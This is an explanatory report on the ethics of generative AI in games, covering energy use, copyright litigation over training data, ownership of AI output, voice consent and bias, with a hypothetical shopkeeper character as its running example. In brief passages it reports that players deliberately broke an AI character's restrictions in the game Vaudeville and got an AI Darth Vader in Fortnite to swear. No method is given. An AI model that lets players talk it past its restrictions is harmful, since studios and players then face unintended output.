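# Ethical issues of generative AI in games: sustainability, copyright, explainability and bias

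## What generative AI does in games and the four ethical concerns

Generative AI systems use machine learning to produce text, images, sound, code or video from patterns in their training data. Game studios use them during development to draft dialogue, sketch characters, write code and translate text. Some also connect the finished game to a model that produces dialogue or makes decisions while people play. Games have used older forms of AI for decades to control enemies that chase the player or traffic that stops at lights, but programmers wrote the rules for that behaviour. A generative model learns its behaviour from enormous collections of existing work, often without the creators' permission.

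Using generative AI in games raises four ethical concerns. Sustainability concerns how much energy the models consume. Copyright covers both the works used to train a model and the ownership of its output. Explainability is how far people can find out why a system gave a particular output. Bias is the tendency of models to portray groups of people in stereotyped or hostile ways. Each concern creates practical work for a studio, and how hard that work is depends mostly on how the models function and when the studio uses them.

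### How a language model produces a line of dialogue

The most important of these systems for games is the large language model (LLM). *Large Language Models and Games* (Gallotta, Todd and colleagues, 2024) describes it as a model that learns from text to produce text in response to other text, and takes "large" to mean a few hundred million parameters or more. Training is the process of setting these parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model.

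To train an LLM, a developer collects a very large body of text, called the training data, and splits it into tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a stretch of text, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters slightly to raise the probability of the token that did follow, and repeats this step an enormous number of times. The resulting parameters are numbers, with no record of which book or forum post shaped which number. The model can still reproduce some passages of its training data nearly word for word, and it also picks up the habits and prejudices of the people who wrote that data.

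Inference means running a trained model to get an output. The user supplies a prompt, the text that the model has to continue. The model produces one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text until the reply is complete. The software usually picks each token partly at random from the likely ones, so the same prompt can produce different replies. Every token takes computation, so a game's bill and electricity use grow with how much its players talk. Nothing in the process checks whether a reply is true, so a model can produce plausible falsehoods, which researchers call hallucinations. In a game, a character might send the player on a quest that does not exist.

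A studio can steer a model by writing instructions into the prompt. It can also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller collection, such as the scripts of the studio's earlier games, and so changing its parameters. Prompting is the usual choice. *LLM-based NPCs in Video Games* (Mian, Bradbury and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 studies of non-player characters (NPCs), the characters controlled by the game rather than by a player. In 37 of the studies, researchers set the character's personality through the prompt, while 12 used fine-tuning, mainly on open-weight models.

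Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, so a studio can run its own copy. A hosted model stays on its provider's servers, and the game reaches it over the internet. Much of the ethics depends on this choice. The provider of a hosted model receives whatever the player types and may change the model without changing its name, so a request that once worked may later produce something quite different. A studio's own copy stays the same, but it needs hardware, and small models that fit on a player's computer can be poor at playing characters. Mian and colleagues cite the example of *Killer on Board*, a research game that ran a three-billion-parameter model locally. Its developers found the model insufficient for giving characters distinct personalities.

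Image and voice generators are built differently from LLMs, but they also learn from large collections of captioned pictures or recorded speech and use energy every time they run.

### Content from before release and content from during play

Valve, which runs the PC game store Steam, asks every studio that sells there about its use of generative AI. Valve's *Content Survey* distinguishes pre-generated content, which a studio creates with the help of AI tools during development, from live-generated content, which AI tools create while the game is running. For live-generated content, the studio must also describe the guardrails that stop the model from producing illegal material. According to PC Gamer's *Steam updates AI disclosure form*, the form now covers only content that ships with the game and that players consume, so it excludes AI coding assistants.

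Someone can review pre-generated text and images before players see them. Live generation removes that opportunity and adds delay. The studies that Mian and colleagues reviewed report waits of 2.6 to 15 seconds for replies from hosted models. Some designers take an approach between the two. In one of those studies, an LLM wrote several versions of each line in different emotional tones before launch, and a simple algorithm chose among them during play, so the model never ran in the player's game. In the browser game *Infinite Craft*, players combine things such as fire and water into new things. A model invents the result of each combination once, and the game stores it for everyone who tries that combination later.

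Live generation is easy to confuse with procedural generation, which is decades older. A designer who wants a shop to stock different goods each day can write a rule that draws five items from a list of forty, with fish more likely in summer. *Left 4 Dead*, a zombie game from 2008, uses similar logic to adjust the number of enemies to how the players are coping. According to *AI-Native Games* (Xu, Meng and colleagues, 2026), such systems select and assemble content within a design space that people have already bounded, and do not usually interpret open-ended input. The four concerns apply much less to these systems because the rules draw on no outside author's work, they need little computation, and a programmer who has the code and the random seed can replay any result. Bias remains possible, since designers write the lists. The term is used loosely, though, and *GPT for Games* (Yang, Kleinman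 and Harteveld, 2025), a review of 177 papers, also counts stories and characters generated by an LLM as procedural generation.

### The uses

Players don't see most of what developers do with generative AI. About 40 percent of developers use it, according to a survey by the games conference GDC that Lane (2026) reported in *40% of game developers use generative AI according to a new report*. In an earlier edition of that survey, GDC found that 81 percent of users used it for research or brainstorming, 47 percent for help with code and 35 percent for prototypes. Only 19 percent used it to generate assets such as art and sound, and 5 percent for player-facing features, according to Wccftech's *AI is theft, I have to use it otherwise I'll get fired*. Company policy in Japan looks similar. Haddick (2026) reported in *Over 85 Percent Of Japanese Game Developers Are Using AI* that of 26 companies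 using generative AI, 12 used it for visual assets and fewer for story, translation, testing or programming.

As a design assistant, a model can offer rough ideas, rework a piece together with a designer, or produce a nearly finished asset. Gallotta and colleagues separate these levels because they leave people with very different amounts of the creative work, which matters later for ownership. Their fullest example is Project AVA, a non-commercial game that Keywords Studios made using generative AI at many stages of production. The models of the time helped the team with ideas, simple starting code and finding errors, but fell short on specific game logic. After a lot of tuning by human artists, the image generators gave a solid basis for concept art, the early pictures that settle how a character or place will look. Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond Copy-and-Paste*, found a similar pattern in 20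 interviews at large and small studios. The studios began with individual staff using AI for manageable tasks and struggled once workflows became more complicated.

Players encounter translation and voices more directly. An LLM can translate a script cheaply, but Mian and colleagues warn that quality drops outside English, especially in languages with little training data, and that a studio may ship culturally insensitive lines without noticing. Speech generators turn text into audio, either during development or in real time. None of the studies in that review, even those that used synthetic performance, examined its legal and ethical issues.

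Other games depend on live generation. Xu and colleagues collected 53 games and prototypes that would not work as designed without the model. Nearly half are narrative adventures, and in 17 the main activity is getting information out of characters, typically by questioning a suspect. Elsewhere the model acts as referee and decides whether a spell written in the player's own words succeeds. An LLM can also be the game master, the role in tabletop role-playing games such as *Dungeons & Dragons* that involves inventing the story and ruling on what the players attempt. An early example, *AI Dungeon*, used a modified GPT-2, a 2019 model. In *CriticaLLM*, Berlaimont, Vanwichelen and colleagues (2026) built an automated game master that runs whole sessions, including exploration and combat, and had tabletop players evaluate it. Gallotta and colleagues expect prejudice from a game master to disturb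 people more than prejudice from an ordinary character, because players grant a game master authority.

A model can also act as a player. Meta's Cicero plays the negotiation game *Diplomacy* by exchanging messages with the other players, and Voyager plays *Minecraft* by writing small programs that carry out its moves.

### Where the list of concerns comes from

Sustainability, copyright, explainability and bias are four of the five ethical concerns listed in Gallotta and colleagues' 2024 survey; the fifth is privacy. *The Ethics of AI in Games* (Melhart, Togelius and colleagues, 2023), written before LLMs had spread through the industry, mainly discusses systems that estimate a player's emotional state and adapt the game to it. Its main concerns are transparency, privacy and the ownership of data and output, with briefer discussion of bias and of who has access to computing power. The 2024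 survey, which shares two authors with the earlier paper, Julian Togelius and Georgios Yannakakis, shifts the emphasis from what a game infers about its players to what a model takes in and produces, and adds energy use as a concern.

Such a list is expert judgement, and the survey describes its approach as working "from the top down". *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025), which discusses the technology in general, covers responsibility, privacy, bias and fairness, and exploitation and alienation, but has no heading for energy or copyright. Ranking concerns by how often researchers raise them gives another order. Among Mian and colleagues' 42 studies, 13 raise hallucination as a safety problem, 11 bias and 5 privacy, and none considers whether a character's dialogue might reproduce copyrighted material. Most such papers are engineering studies, which probably explains the omission. A studio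 that had to satisfy a publisher's lawyers would put copyright near the top.

Privacy differs from the other four entries because it concerns what players hand over, rather than what a studio builds into a game and what comes out of it. It arises mainly when a game sends players' words to a hosted model. In that case, privacy becomes part of keeping records and telling players what happens to their conversations.

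### A shopkeeper, from first sketch to live conversation

A hypothetical example shows where each concern arises. A small studio is making a fantasy role-playing game with a village shop. The shopkeeper is a widow of about sixty who sells rope and lamp oil and distrusts strangers.

The character starts as concept art. An artist asks an image generator for twenty portraits, picks one and repaints it. A writer then asks a hosted LLM for two hundred lines of dialogue, keeps sixty and rewrites most of those, and a model translates the result into German and Japanese. Copyright is the first concern, because both generators were trained on other people's pictures and prose. It arises again when the studio wants to own the portrait and the sixty lines. Bias can also enter at this stage. If all twenty portraits show the same stooped old woman, or if the lines make her greedy as soon as the writer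 gives her a foreign name, the training data has shaped the character in a way nobody intended. The writer can at least see this and fix it. Energy use is a minor concern because the studio generates the material only once, however many people play.

The studio next uses a speech generator to voice the sixty lines. Someone has to find out whose recordings trained the generator and whether those performers agreed. Choosing an accent is also a decision about portrayal, because accents in the game mark who is rich and who is a peasant.

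Up to this point everything is pre-generated. If the studio then lets players type anything they like to her, the model has to run during play, and every reply uses energy. When a player asks whether the bridge is safe, the game assembles a prompt from her personality, the recent conversation, the state of the world (her stock, her prices, the flood two days ago) and a set of rules, such as never to offer goods that she does not have. This is the most common design in Mian and colleagues' review. The model keeps no memory between requests, so the game sends all of this again with the next question. If the prompt runs to 800 tokens and the reply to 40, and ten thousand people a day each exchange twenty lines with her, that makes 200,000 requests and 168 million tokens a day for one villager. For a large game, Mian and colleagues assume a million daily players and fifty exchanges each, or 50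 million requests a day.

Explainability becomes a concern when a player complains about something an AI character said. Suppose a shopkeeper tells a player that the miller dropped a key down the well, and the player spends an hour searching for a key that does not exist. To find the cause, the studio needs the exact prompt, the reply and the model version, and if it kept none of them it can only guess. A player may also report bias, such as the shopkeeper quoting higher prices to characters with certain names, in lines that nobody at the studio has read. Copyright becomes a concern if another player coaxes her into reciting someone else's song lyric. Mian and colleagues cite a study of the detective game *Vaudeville* in which players deliberately broke the characters' restrictions and shared the methods that worked. The provider of the hosted model also receives everything that players type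 to the shopkeeper.

The studio could instead ship a small open-weight model with the game. Conversations would then stay on the player's machine, and the model would not change without warning. However, the player would supply the electricity, and the shopkeeper's dialogue might be duller.

### The order of the work

A studio's first task is to check the rights in a model's training data, because changing the model is easy before the studio has made anything with it and much harder once the shopkeeper's face is on the box. Ownership comes next, since it can depend on how much of the work people did, and the writer has to save drafts as proof while working. The studio can estimate energy use when it designs the live conversation, because by then it has a candidate model and a guess at the number of players. It must start keeping records before the first reply that anyone might question. Tests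 for bias need a character who already talks, so the studio runs them shortly before release and again after every change to the model or the prompt. Only then can it tell players accurately what it did. The studio decides provisionally on the first day whether to use generative AI at all, but it needs the results of all the other tasks to decide well, and the answer may differ for the portrait, the voice and the conversation.

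## Checking the rights in a model's training data

To train a model, a developer downloads and stores books, pictures or recordings, makes cleaned versions, and repeatedly loads those into memory while the training software adjusts the model's parameters. Copyright gives authors control over copying, so each copy needs either the owner's permission or a legal exception. If the finished model can reproduce a passage from a work, a court may also treat the model itself as a copy.

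A studio that uses a vendor's hosted model does not copy the training data itself, but it is still responsible for what it ships. It also has a practical reason to check how the vendor obtained and used that data, because a vendor that loses in court may have to change or withdraw the model in the middle of a production. A studio that fine-tunes a model on outside material does copy that material.

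### What American courts have decided

US copyright law has no specific exception for AI training, so developers rely on fair use. Under this defence, a judge weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the user took, and the effect on its market. Two federal judges in San Francisco applied the defence to language models within days of each other in June 2025.

In a suit by three book authors against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, Judge William Alsup held that AI companies may train on books they have bought legally. He did not extend this to illegal copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026). In a suit by thirteen authors against Meta, Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company, but largely because the authors had brought so little evidence of harm to their sales. He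 wrote that training without permission would be illegal in many circumstances, since a model can fill the market with works that compete with the ones it learned from, a harm lawyers call market dilution. Alsup had compared the same complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write well. Chhabria rejected the comparison because no pupil can produce countless competing books at almost no cost.

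Anthropic still faced a trial for downloading books from two pirate libraries, and it settled for $1.5 billion. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) puts the payment at about $3,000 a book, four times the usual minimum award of $750. By April 2026, owners had filed claims for 440,490 of the 482,460 listed books. Three law firms and one class member appealed. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that the firms' appeals concern lawyers' fees, while the class member objects to the size of the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books.

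The settlement covers only books with a standard identifier whose owners had registered them in time with the US Copyright Office, so the owner of a game script or soundtrack gets nothing from it. The authors gave up their claims over past copying but kept those over what the models produce and over anything Anthropic did from 25 August 2025 onwards. The $3,000 is compensation for piracy and a poor guide to what a training licence should cost. Silicon Canals notes that Alsup's fair-use ruling survives the settlement but binds no other court.

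On 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit became the first appeals court to rule on AI training, in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026). Westlaw, a legal research database owned by Thomson Reuters, adds short summaries called headnotes to court opinions. A start-up, ROSS Intelligence, wanted a search engine that would answer lawyers' questions with passages from those opinions. It hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a question and four to six passages graded from great to irrelevant, and the contractor's writers took many of the questions from headnotes. Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote for the court that ROSS's use of 2,243 headnotes was not fair use.

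ROSS argued that its users never saw a headnote. The court considered the product, not just the training step, and found that both companies used the headnotes to help people find relevant law. ROSS also could have written its questions from millions of free opinions. *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the court's reply: "Unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

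The judges distinguished ROSS's system from generative AI because it created no new expression and only returned existing text. A model that writes dialogue has a better claim to a new purpose. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal's Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, adds that headnotes are less creative than novels and that ROSS competed with Westlaw more directly than a chatbot competes with a novelist. Even so, the ruling's reach is in dispute. Rights holders welcomed it, as in Madigan's *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026), while Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), calls it a disservice to fair use. The trial judge had also changed his mind, revising his 2023 opinion before ruling against ROSS (Bibas, 2025).

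Game studios should take the ruling seriously if they fine-tune a model on a rival's quests to write quests for a competing game, because their position would then be much closer to ROSS's than to Anthropic's or Meta's. Hiring a contractor to collect the quests would not obviously help, because ROSS did not contest that it was responsible for its contractor's copying.

The largest pending case combines about a dozen suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft. In September 2026 the parties asked Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan to decide the fair-use question without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein admitted 56 briefs from outsiders, including the actors' and screenwriters' unions for the plaintiffs and the image generator Midjourney for the defendants. The publishers claim rights in 10.8 million works,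 according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). Several of the briefs attack the market-dilution theory behind Chhabria's warning. For game music, the litigation to watch is against Suno, a song generator. *Creative & media* (AIAIAI.FYI) counts nine copyright cases against it in three federal districts.

### Europe, Britain and Japan

Article 4 of the European Union's 2019 copyright directive makes an exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. Anyone with lawful access to a work may copy it for this purpose unless the owner has opted out. *Reshaping the Game*, a legal guide for game companies by Belitz and Hembt, gives the example of a program that collects public game reviews, forum discussions and fan wikis. They think the exception would not cover most in-game designs, because those are behind a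 paywall. But the directive's preamble also counts access through a subscription or contract as lawful, so the case of a purchased game may be less clear than they suggest.

An opt-out can fail because of its form. In December 2025, the higher regional court in Hamburg ruled against a photographer who had sued LAION, the organisation behind a list of web images used to train image generators. The picture agency's website had forbidden automated copying in ordinary prose, and the photographer had not shown that software in 2021 could read such a notice. An artist who writes "no AI" under a portfolio may therefore not have reserved any rights, at least against older scrapes.

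A separate EU law, the AI Act, requires providers of general-purpose models, which include most LLMs, to document the model, adopt a policy for respecting copyright, and publish a summary of the training data. A studio that uses such a model normally does not have these duties, but it can become a provider by modifying a model heavily or, as Belitz and Hembt warn, by building an unpublished model into its game. The European Commission's guidelines set the indicative threshold for modification at a third of the computing power used in the original training. Ordinary fine-tuning on a studio's old scripts uses far less.

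Courts in London and Munich disagreed in November 2025 on whether a trained model contains copies of the works it was trained on. In London, the picture agency Getty Images had dropped its main claim against Stability AI because it could not show that training took place in Britain. It argued instead that the image generator Stable Diffusion was itself an infringing copy. The High Court rejected this because it found that the model does not store the pictures, and Getty got permission to appeal. A week later, the regional court in Munich ruled on a claim by GEMA, the German society that collects songwriters' royalties. OpenAI's chatbot had reproduced the lyrics of nine well-known German songs in response to simple requests. The court held that the model's parameters contained the lyrics, that this was a reproduction, and that the copyright exception for text mining did not cover it. It also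 held OpenAI, not the users, responsible for the output.

The legality of training models in Britain remains mostly untested. The existing exception for text and data analysis covers only non-commercial research, so commercial developers can't rely on it. In late 2024 the government proposed an EU-style exception with an opt-out for rights holders, but backed away from it after protests by musicians, writers and artists.

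Japan is more permissive. Since 2019, Article 30-4 of its Copyright Act has allowed copying a work for purposes other than enjoying its expression, and the government interprets this as covering most training. The exception does not apply where the copying would unreasonably harm the copyright owner, and 2024 official guidance suggests that it may not cover fine-tuning meant to reproduce a particular creator's expression. Japanese rights holders dispute the exception's scope. In October 2025, CODA, an anti-piracy body whose members include the game companies Bandai Namco and Square Enix, asked OpenAI to stop training its video generator Sora 2 on members' work without permission.

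A studio that sells its games worldwide cannot rely on the most permissive country's copyright rules, because a model trained lawfully in Japan can still reproduce a protected character in a game sold in Germany.

### Whether lawful copying can still wrong an artist

Artists who object to scraping usually ask for consent, credit and pay. The rulings above do not settle whether they deserve these, because judges decide only what the statute requires, and the European and Japanese exceptions predate modern image generators.

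The shopkeeper's portrait shows the case for the artists most clearly. A few years ago the studio would have paid a concept artist to explore faces for her. The generator can do the job because thousands of concept artists put their portfolios online to get hired, and the studio now benefits from those portfolios by not hiring anyone. The artists accepted that other people would look at their pictures and learn from them, but they had no reason to expect a company to copy all of them at once and sell the resulting skill to their clients. An opt-out does not answer this, because it puts the burden on the artists, who gain nothing from the arrangement, and comes after many of the models have been built. On this view, a studio that benefits owes the artists something, whether or not a court can make it pay.

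One argument against requiring consent is that nobody owns a style, and every concept artist learned by studying pictures without asking. Games have benefited more from this freedom than most arts, since whole genres grew out of designers copying each other's rules. A single portfolio among billions of images also contributes so little that removing it would not noticeably change any output, so it is hard to say that a studio used that artist's work in particular. A consent rule might not help artists either. In the Anthropic settlement, publishers whose contracts are still in force take half of each payment by default, and Writer Beware calculates that one of them, Bloomsbury, stands to receive about $21 million. Authors whose publishers had failed to register their books got nothing. If models needed permission for everything, companies with large catalogues would collect the fees, and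 small studios would have to pay them.

The comparison between a model and a human learner is weaker than it looks because, as Chhabria argued, a student who learns to draw does not become a service that undercuts all of her teachers at once. But this objection is about lost work rather than consent, and artists would lose the same commissions to a model trained entirely on licensed pictures. A licensed model should therefore satisfy someone who cares mainly about consent but not someone who cares mainly about livelihoods. Public arguments about AI art in games tend to mix up these two concerns.

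Consent matters most when a studio targets particular people. If it fine-tunes a generator on one illustrator's portfolio, or puts a living artist's name in the prompt, that person's contribution is large and identifiable, and the studio can ask permission with one email. For a general model trained on billions of works, crediting each creator is impossible and individual payments would be tiny. A studio can still prefer vendors that paid for their data and honoured opt-outs, and keep paying artists for the work that matters most.

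### Listing the models and questioning the vendors

The first practical step is to list every model used on the project. Besides the obvious ones, these include generative fill in the image editor, an assistant in the game engine, a code-completion plug-in, a denoiser or voice tool in the audio software, and whatever the studio's translation agency and freelance artists use. Art bought from an online asset store may also be AI output. The list should give each model's name and version, its vendor, who uses it, and whether its output ships with the game. Belitz and Hembt describe the worst case as "Shadow AI", meaning tools that staff use without the company knowing. A flat ban tends to produce more of it, so a studio gets a better list if people can report the tools they use without fear of punishment.

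The studio can then put the same questions to each vendor in writing:

1. What material did the developer train on, and how did it obtain the files?
2. Which licences cover the material, and did the creators agree to them or only the platform that hosted the work?
3. How did the developer find and respect opt-outs?
4. Has it published the training-data summary that the EU requires?
5. Will it train on what the studio uploads?
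6. Against which claims will it indemnify the studio, up to what sum and on what conditions?

Vendors often answer the first question with "publicly available data", which describes where the files were but not whether anyone had permission to use them. Some vendors only resell access to another company's model and cannot answer, so the questions go to that company.

An indemnity is a promise to cover the customer's costs if someone sues over the model's output. Belitz and Hembt call it arguably the most critical clause in a contract with an AI vendor, but warn that it cannot stop an injunction, a court order to cease using the infringing material. A studio with a full indemnity may still have to remove a character from a released game. Indemnities also come with conditions, such as Microsoft's requirement that customers keep the content filters switched on. A customer who deliberately asks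 for a famous character should expect no help from any vendor. A start-up with little money may be unable to pay what its indemnity promises. Open-weight models usually come with no indemnity, so a studio that downloads one to keep its game stable and its players' words private carries the copyright risk alone.

Vendors' claims about licensed data deserve some checking. Adobe promoted its image generator Firefly as commercially safe because it had trained on Adobe's stock library and on works out of copyright. In 2024 Bloomberg reported that about five percent of the training images were themselves AI-generated, some of them by Midjourney, which had trained on scraped pictures. Contributors to the stock library had also complained that they could not opt out, since Adobe relied on terms they had accepted before Firefly existed. Firefly was still legally safer than a model trained on scraped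 images, but its use of licensed data was weak evidence that artists had agreed to the training.

Data from inside the studio raises a similar problem. In the United States an employer normally owns what its staff artists make, so a studio may train on twenty years of its own concept art without asking the people who drew it. But the moral claim belongs to the artists, several of whom have probably left the company. No ordinary studio has enough text or pictures to train a capable model from scratch, so a model advertised as "trained on our own art" is nearly always a general model, built on scraped data, that the studio has fine-tuned. A studio whose store page says the model uses no scraped data is misinforming its players, usually without meaning to.

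Models trained on scraped data are still the most capable and the most common. The remaining risk of using one is small for a writer who wants twenty ideas for a village festival, but it grows as the output gets closer to the finished game and more central to its identity. Belitz and Hembt recommend sorting content by this risk, with people creating the main characters and AI limited to repetitive or peripheral items. This advice is also relevant to who owns the result, which is governed by separate rules.

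### Memorisation and near-copies

The dispute between London and Munich is partly about memorisation, which researchers can measure. A model has memorised a passage of its training data if it has stored it well enough to reproduce it. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, A. Feder Cooper, Aaron Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) tested open-weight models for memorisation. They slid a 100-token window through a book, gave the model the first 50 tokens of each window, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. They counted a passage as memorised if that probability exceeded one half.

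The test is much stricter than it sounds because the probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. To give a 50-token passage a probability of one half, the model has to give the correct tokens an average probability of about 98.6 percent. It cannot do that by chance or through a good general sense of English prose.

By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters had memorised 42 percent of the first *Harry Potter* book. An earlier Llama model of similar size had memorised about 4 percent, so newer models do not necessarily memorise less. For most books, the figure was close to zero. It was 0.13 percent for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta. The most likely explanation is that the web is full of *Harry Potter* quotations and copies, and each one raises the probability that the model assigns to the same text.

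These results fit neither court's account perfectly. A model does not hold a library of its training data, as the London judge said of the image generator, but it can hold a large part of one famous book, which is roughly what the Munich judges found for famous songs. For a studio, the main risk is therefore copying well-known work. The two hundred lines drafted for the shopkeeper may well contain a line from Tolkien but probably nothing from an obscure fantasy novel. Similarly, an image request for "a small yellow electric creature" may produce a character close to Nintendo's Pikachu.

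Checking pre-generated content is manageable. The studio can run a reverse image search on each picture that will ship, search the web for distinctive phrases in the text, and turn on the setting in several code assistants that blocks suggestions matching public code. Someone who knows a lot of games should then review the results, because copyright also protects a character against close imitation in a new pose, which a reverse image search can miss. Prompts should not name living artists or existing characters, and saving the prompts helps because they are useful evidence of good faith. A search that finds no match proves little about a style or about a picture that was never online.

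Studios can't review live-generated output in this way. Belitz and Hembt think courts may well attribute the output to the company that put the model in the game, and the Munich ruling supports this view. To stop players from coaxing the shopkeeper into singing a current hit, the studio can filter her replies against a list of lyrics and have her refuse requests to recite anything. It can also limit her to subjects and phrases prepared in advance, which is safer but makes her duller. Some protected material will get through any of these measures, so the studio needs a way for rights holders to report it and someone who can change the filter the same day.

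### Voices

Consent is a particular problem with voices because a cloned voice points to one person. Copyright protects a recording but generally not the sound of a voice. Performers therefore rely on contracts, privacy law and the right of publicity, which lets people in many US states control commercial use of their identity. According to AIAIAI.FYI, the songwriter Jason Isbell and other musicians make no copyright claims in the amended complaint of November 2026 in their class action against Suno, relying instead on publicity rights and an Illinois law on biometric data. DLA Piper's *Lessons from the world of play* (2025) lists training a synthetic voice on an actor's performance without explicit consent among the open legal questions for games.

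American video game performers won some control over AI copies of themselves by striking. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA stopped work for the major game companies in July 2024, mainly over AI, and members ratified a new agreement a year later with about 95 percent in favour. It requires consent and disclosure before a company uses a digital replica, an AI-made copy of a performer's voice or likeness. Performers can also suspend their consent for new material during a strike, so companies can't use the replicas to replace them. The agreement protects people who work under a union contract in the United States. Actors in Warsaw or Manila, and Americans who take non-union jobs, have only their individual contracts.

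In May 2025, Epic Games added a Darth Vader character to *Fortnite* that talked with players in an AI-generated version of James Earl Jones's voice. Jones had died the year before, and his family had agreed to the use. SAG-AFTRA still filed a labour complaint, arguing that Epic's subsidiary had replaced the work of living performers without bargaining over it. Players also got the character to swear within hours, and Epic had to correct it. Actors who license their voices for live generation are therefore agreeing to lines that nobody has written yet.

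The contract for a voice should say which game and languages it covers, whether the model may produce lines during play, what the character may never say, how long the licence lasts, and how the performer gets paid for new lines. For a ready-made voice from a speech service, the studio should ask whether an identifiable person recorded it and what that person agreed to.

For the shooter *Arc Raiders*, released in October 2025, the Swedish studio Embark hired actors whose contracts allowed it to generate further lines from their recordings. It used text-to-speech mostly for functional calls, such as the names of items and places, so that it could add new ones without booking a session. Critics and players still objected, and Eurogamer gave the game two stars out of five, partly because of the voices. Bloomberg Law's *AI Mistakes Are Infuriating Gamers as Developers Seek Savings* (2026) reported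 that by February 2026 the developer was calling the backlash against AI in games "sensational". Embark later re-recorded some of the lines with actors, and its chief executive conceded that a professional actor sounds better. The performers had consented and been paid, so the remaining objections were about quality and about the recording sessions that Embark no longer had to book. A better contract would not resolve these objections, so a studio has to weigh them when it decides whether to use a synthetic voice at all.

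## Establishing who owns what a model generates

A studio that has checked the rights in its models may still not own what they produce. Copyright belongs to authors, and most countries accept only people as authors. If a portrait has no human author, a competitor may copy it into another game. Ownership matters most when a studio wants to sell figurines of a character, license it for a film or sell the whole company, because the other party's lawyers will ask for proof of ownership.

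### The American rule on human authors

In 2019 the computer scientist Stephen Thaler applied to the US Copyright Office to register a picture made by his AI system, the Creativity Machine, which he named as the only author. The Office refused, and in March 2025 a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the refusal, relying on the wording of the Copyright Act. The court reasoned that the Act makes sense only if authors are human, because copyright generally lasts for the author's life plus 70 years and a widow or children can exercise some of the rights after the author's death. On 2 March 2026 the Supreme Court declined without comment to hear Thaler's appeal (Bomboy, *Supreme Court denies artificial intelligence authorship claim for artwork copyright*, 2026). *US Supreme Court Declines to Consider Whether AI Alone Can Create Copyrighted Works* (Morgan Lewis, 2026) points out that the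 Court can still consider the human authorship requirement in another case.

Thaler claimed no part in making the picture, so the judges never had to decide how much a person must contribute for a work to be copyrighted. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 2* (2025) is more useful to a studio, whose staff are involved at nearly every stage. Courts can disagree with the Office's reading of the law, but in the meantime that reading determines what the Office will register.

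### How much a person has to contribute

The US Copyright Office holds that a prompt alone does not make its writer the author of the output. It compares prompting to commissioning a work. In a dispute over a sculpture, US courts held that the organisation that ordered it had supplied only ideas, however detailed its suggestions were. Copyright does not cover ideas, so an author has to turn the idea into particular words, lines or sounds.

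To show how much a prompt leaves open, the US Copyright Office asked Google's Gemini for a picture of a cat in glasses and a robe, reading the Sunday newspaper and smoking a pipe, with instructions about lighting and style. The picture included the cat and the pipe but not the "highly detailed wood" in the prompt. The model also filled in details the prompt didn't specify, including the cat's breed, pose and expression, and a human hand holding the newspaper. When the Office ran the same prompt again, the picture showed a very different cat.

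In the US Copyright Office's view, rewriting a prompt hundreds of times doesn't give the user copyright in the output, because copyright protects original expression, not effort. Picking the best result doesn't either. Daniel Gervais, a law professor who sent comments to the Office, compared picking a result to walking into a gallery with an elephant at sunset in mind and finding a painting that fits.

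Jason Allen is testing this position in court. In 2022 he entered prompts into Midjourney at least 624 times, chose one image, edited it in Photoshop and enlarged it. It won a prize at the Colorado State Fair. The U.S. Copyright Office offered to consider registering his edits if he excluded the image Midjourney generated, but he declined and sued in 2024. He argues that photographers get copyright even when luck decides much of the picture, so the Office is holding AI users to a stricter standard. The Office's *Defendants’ Response to Plaintiff’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) answers that one Midjourney prompt can produce images with different subjects, compositions and lighting, so the person who typed it cannot have decided those things.

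By May 2026 both sides had finished their briefs and were awaiting a ruling, according to IP & Media Law Updates' *Copyrighting AI and Art* (2026). Anyone relying on the Office's position should check whether the judge has ruled since. A win for Allen would probably only send his application back to the Office for a new decision.

Allen's comparison with photography holds for luck but is weaker otherwise, since a photographer who gets a lucky shot still chose the place, the angle and the exposure. Three other law professors, Pamela Samuelson, Christopher Sprigman and Matthew Sag, told the Office that a detailed enough prompt should make its writer the author. The Office accepts that better technology could change its conclusion. Image generators now follow instructions much more closely than they did in January 2025, so the absence of the wood the prompt asked for is no longer strong evidence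 for that conclusion. But a model still has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out, and a written description of a face leaves out nearly everything that would let someone recognise it.

A person can also give the model their own image to work from. Kris Kashtanova drew a masklike face with roses growing from it, uploaded the drawing and asked for a photorealistic version. The Office registered the result, *Rose Enigma*, but only for the parts of the drawing still visible in it, such as the outline of the mask and the arrangement of the stems. Ankit Sahni uploaded his own photograph of a sunset and asked for the style of Van Gogh's *The Starry Night*. The Office refused to register the result because his photograph was no longer clearly visible in it. Sahni sued in May 2026, and according to IP & Media Law Updates, he may have a stronger case than Allen because he began with his own work.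 The two decisions are hard to distinguish in principle, but an artist who uses a generator to finish a sketch probably has a better chance of registration if the sketch's lines remain visible.

Selecting and arranging AI output can also count as authorship. Kashtanova wrote the text of the comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* and generated its images with Midjourney. The Office registered the text and the selection and arrangement of the text and images, but not the images themselves. Arranging only two or three elements is generally not enough. If someone edits an output creatively, copyright covers the edits but not the original output. When a user marks one region of an image and regenerates it, the Office judges case by case whether that counts as authorship.

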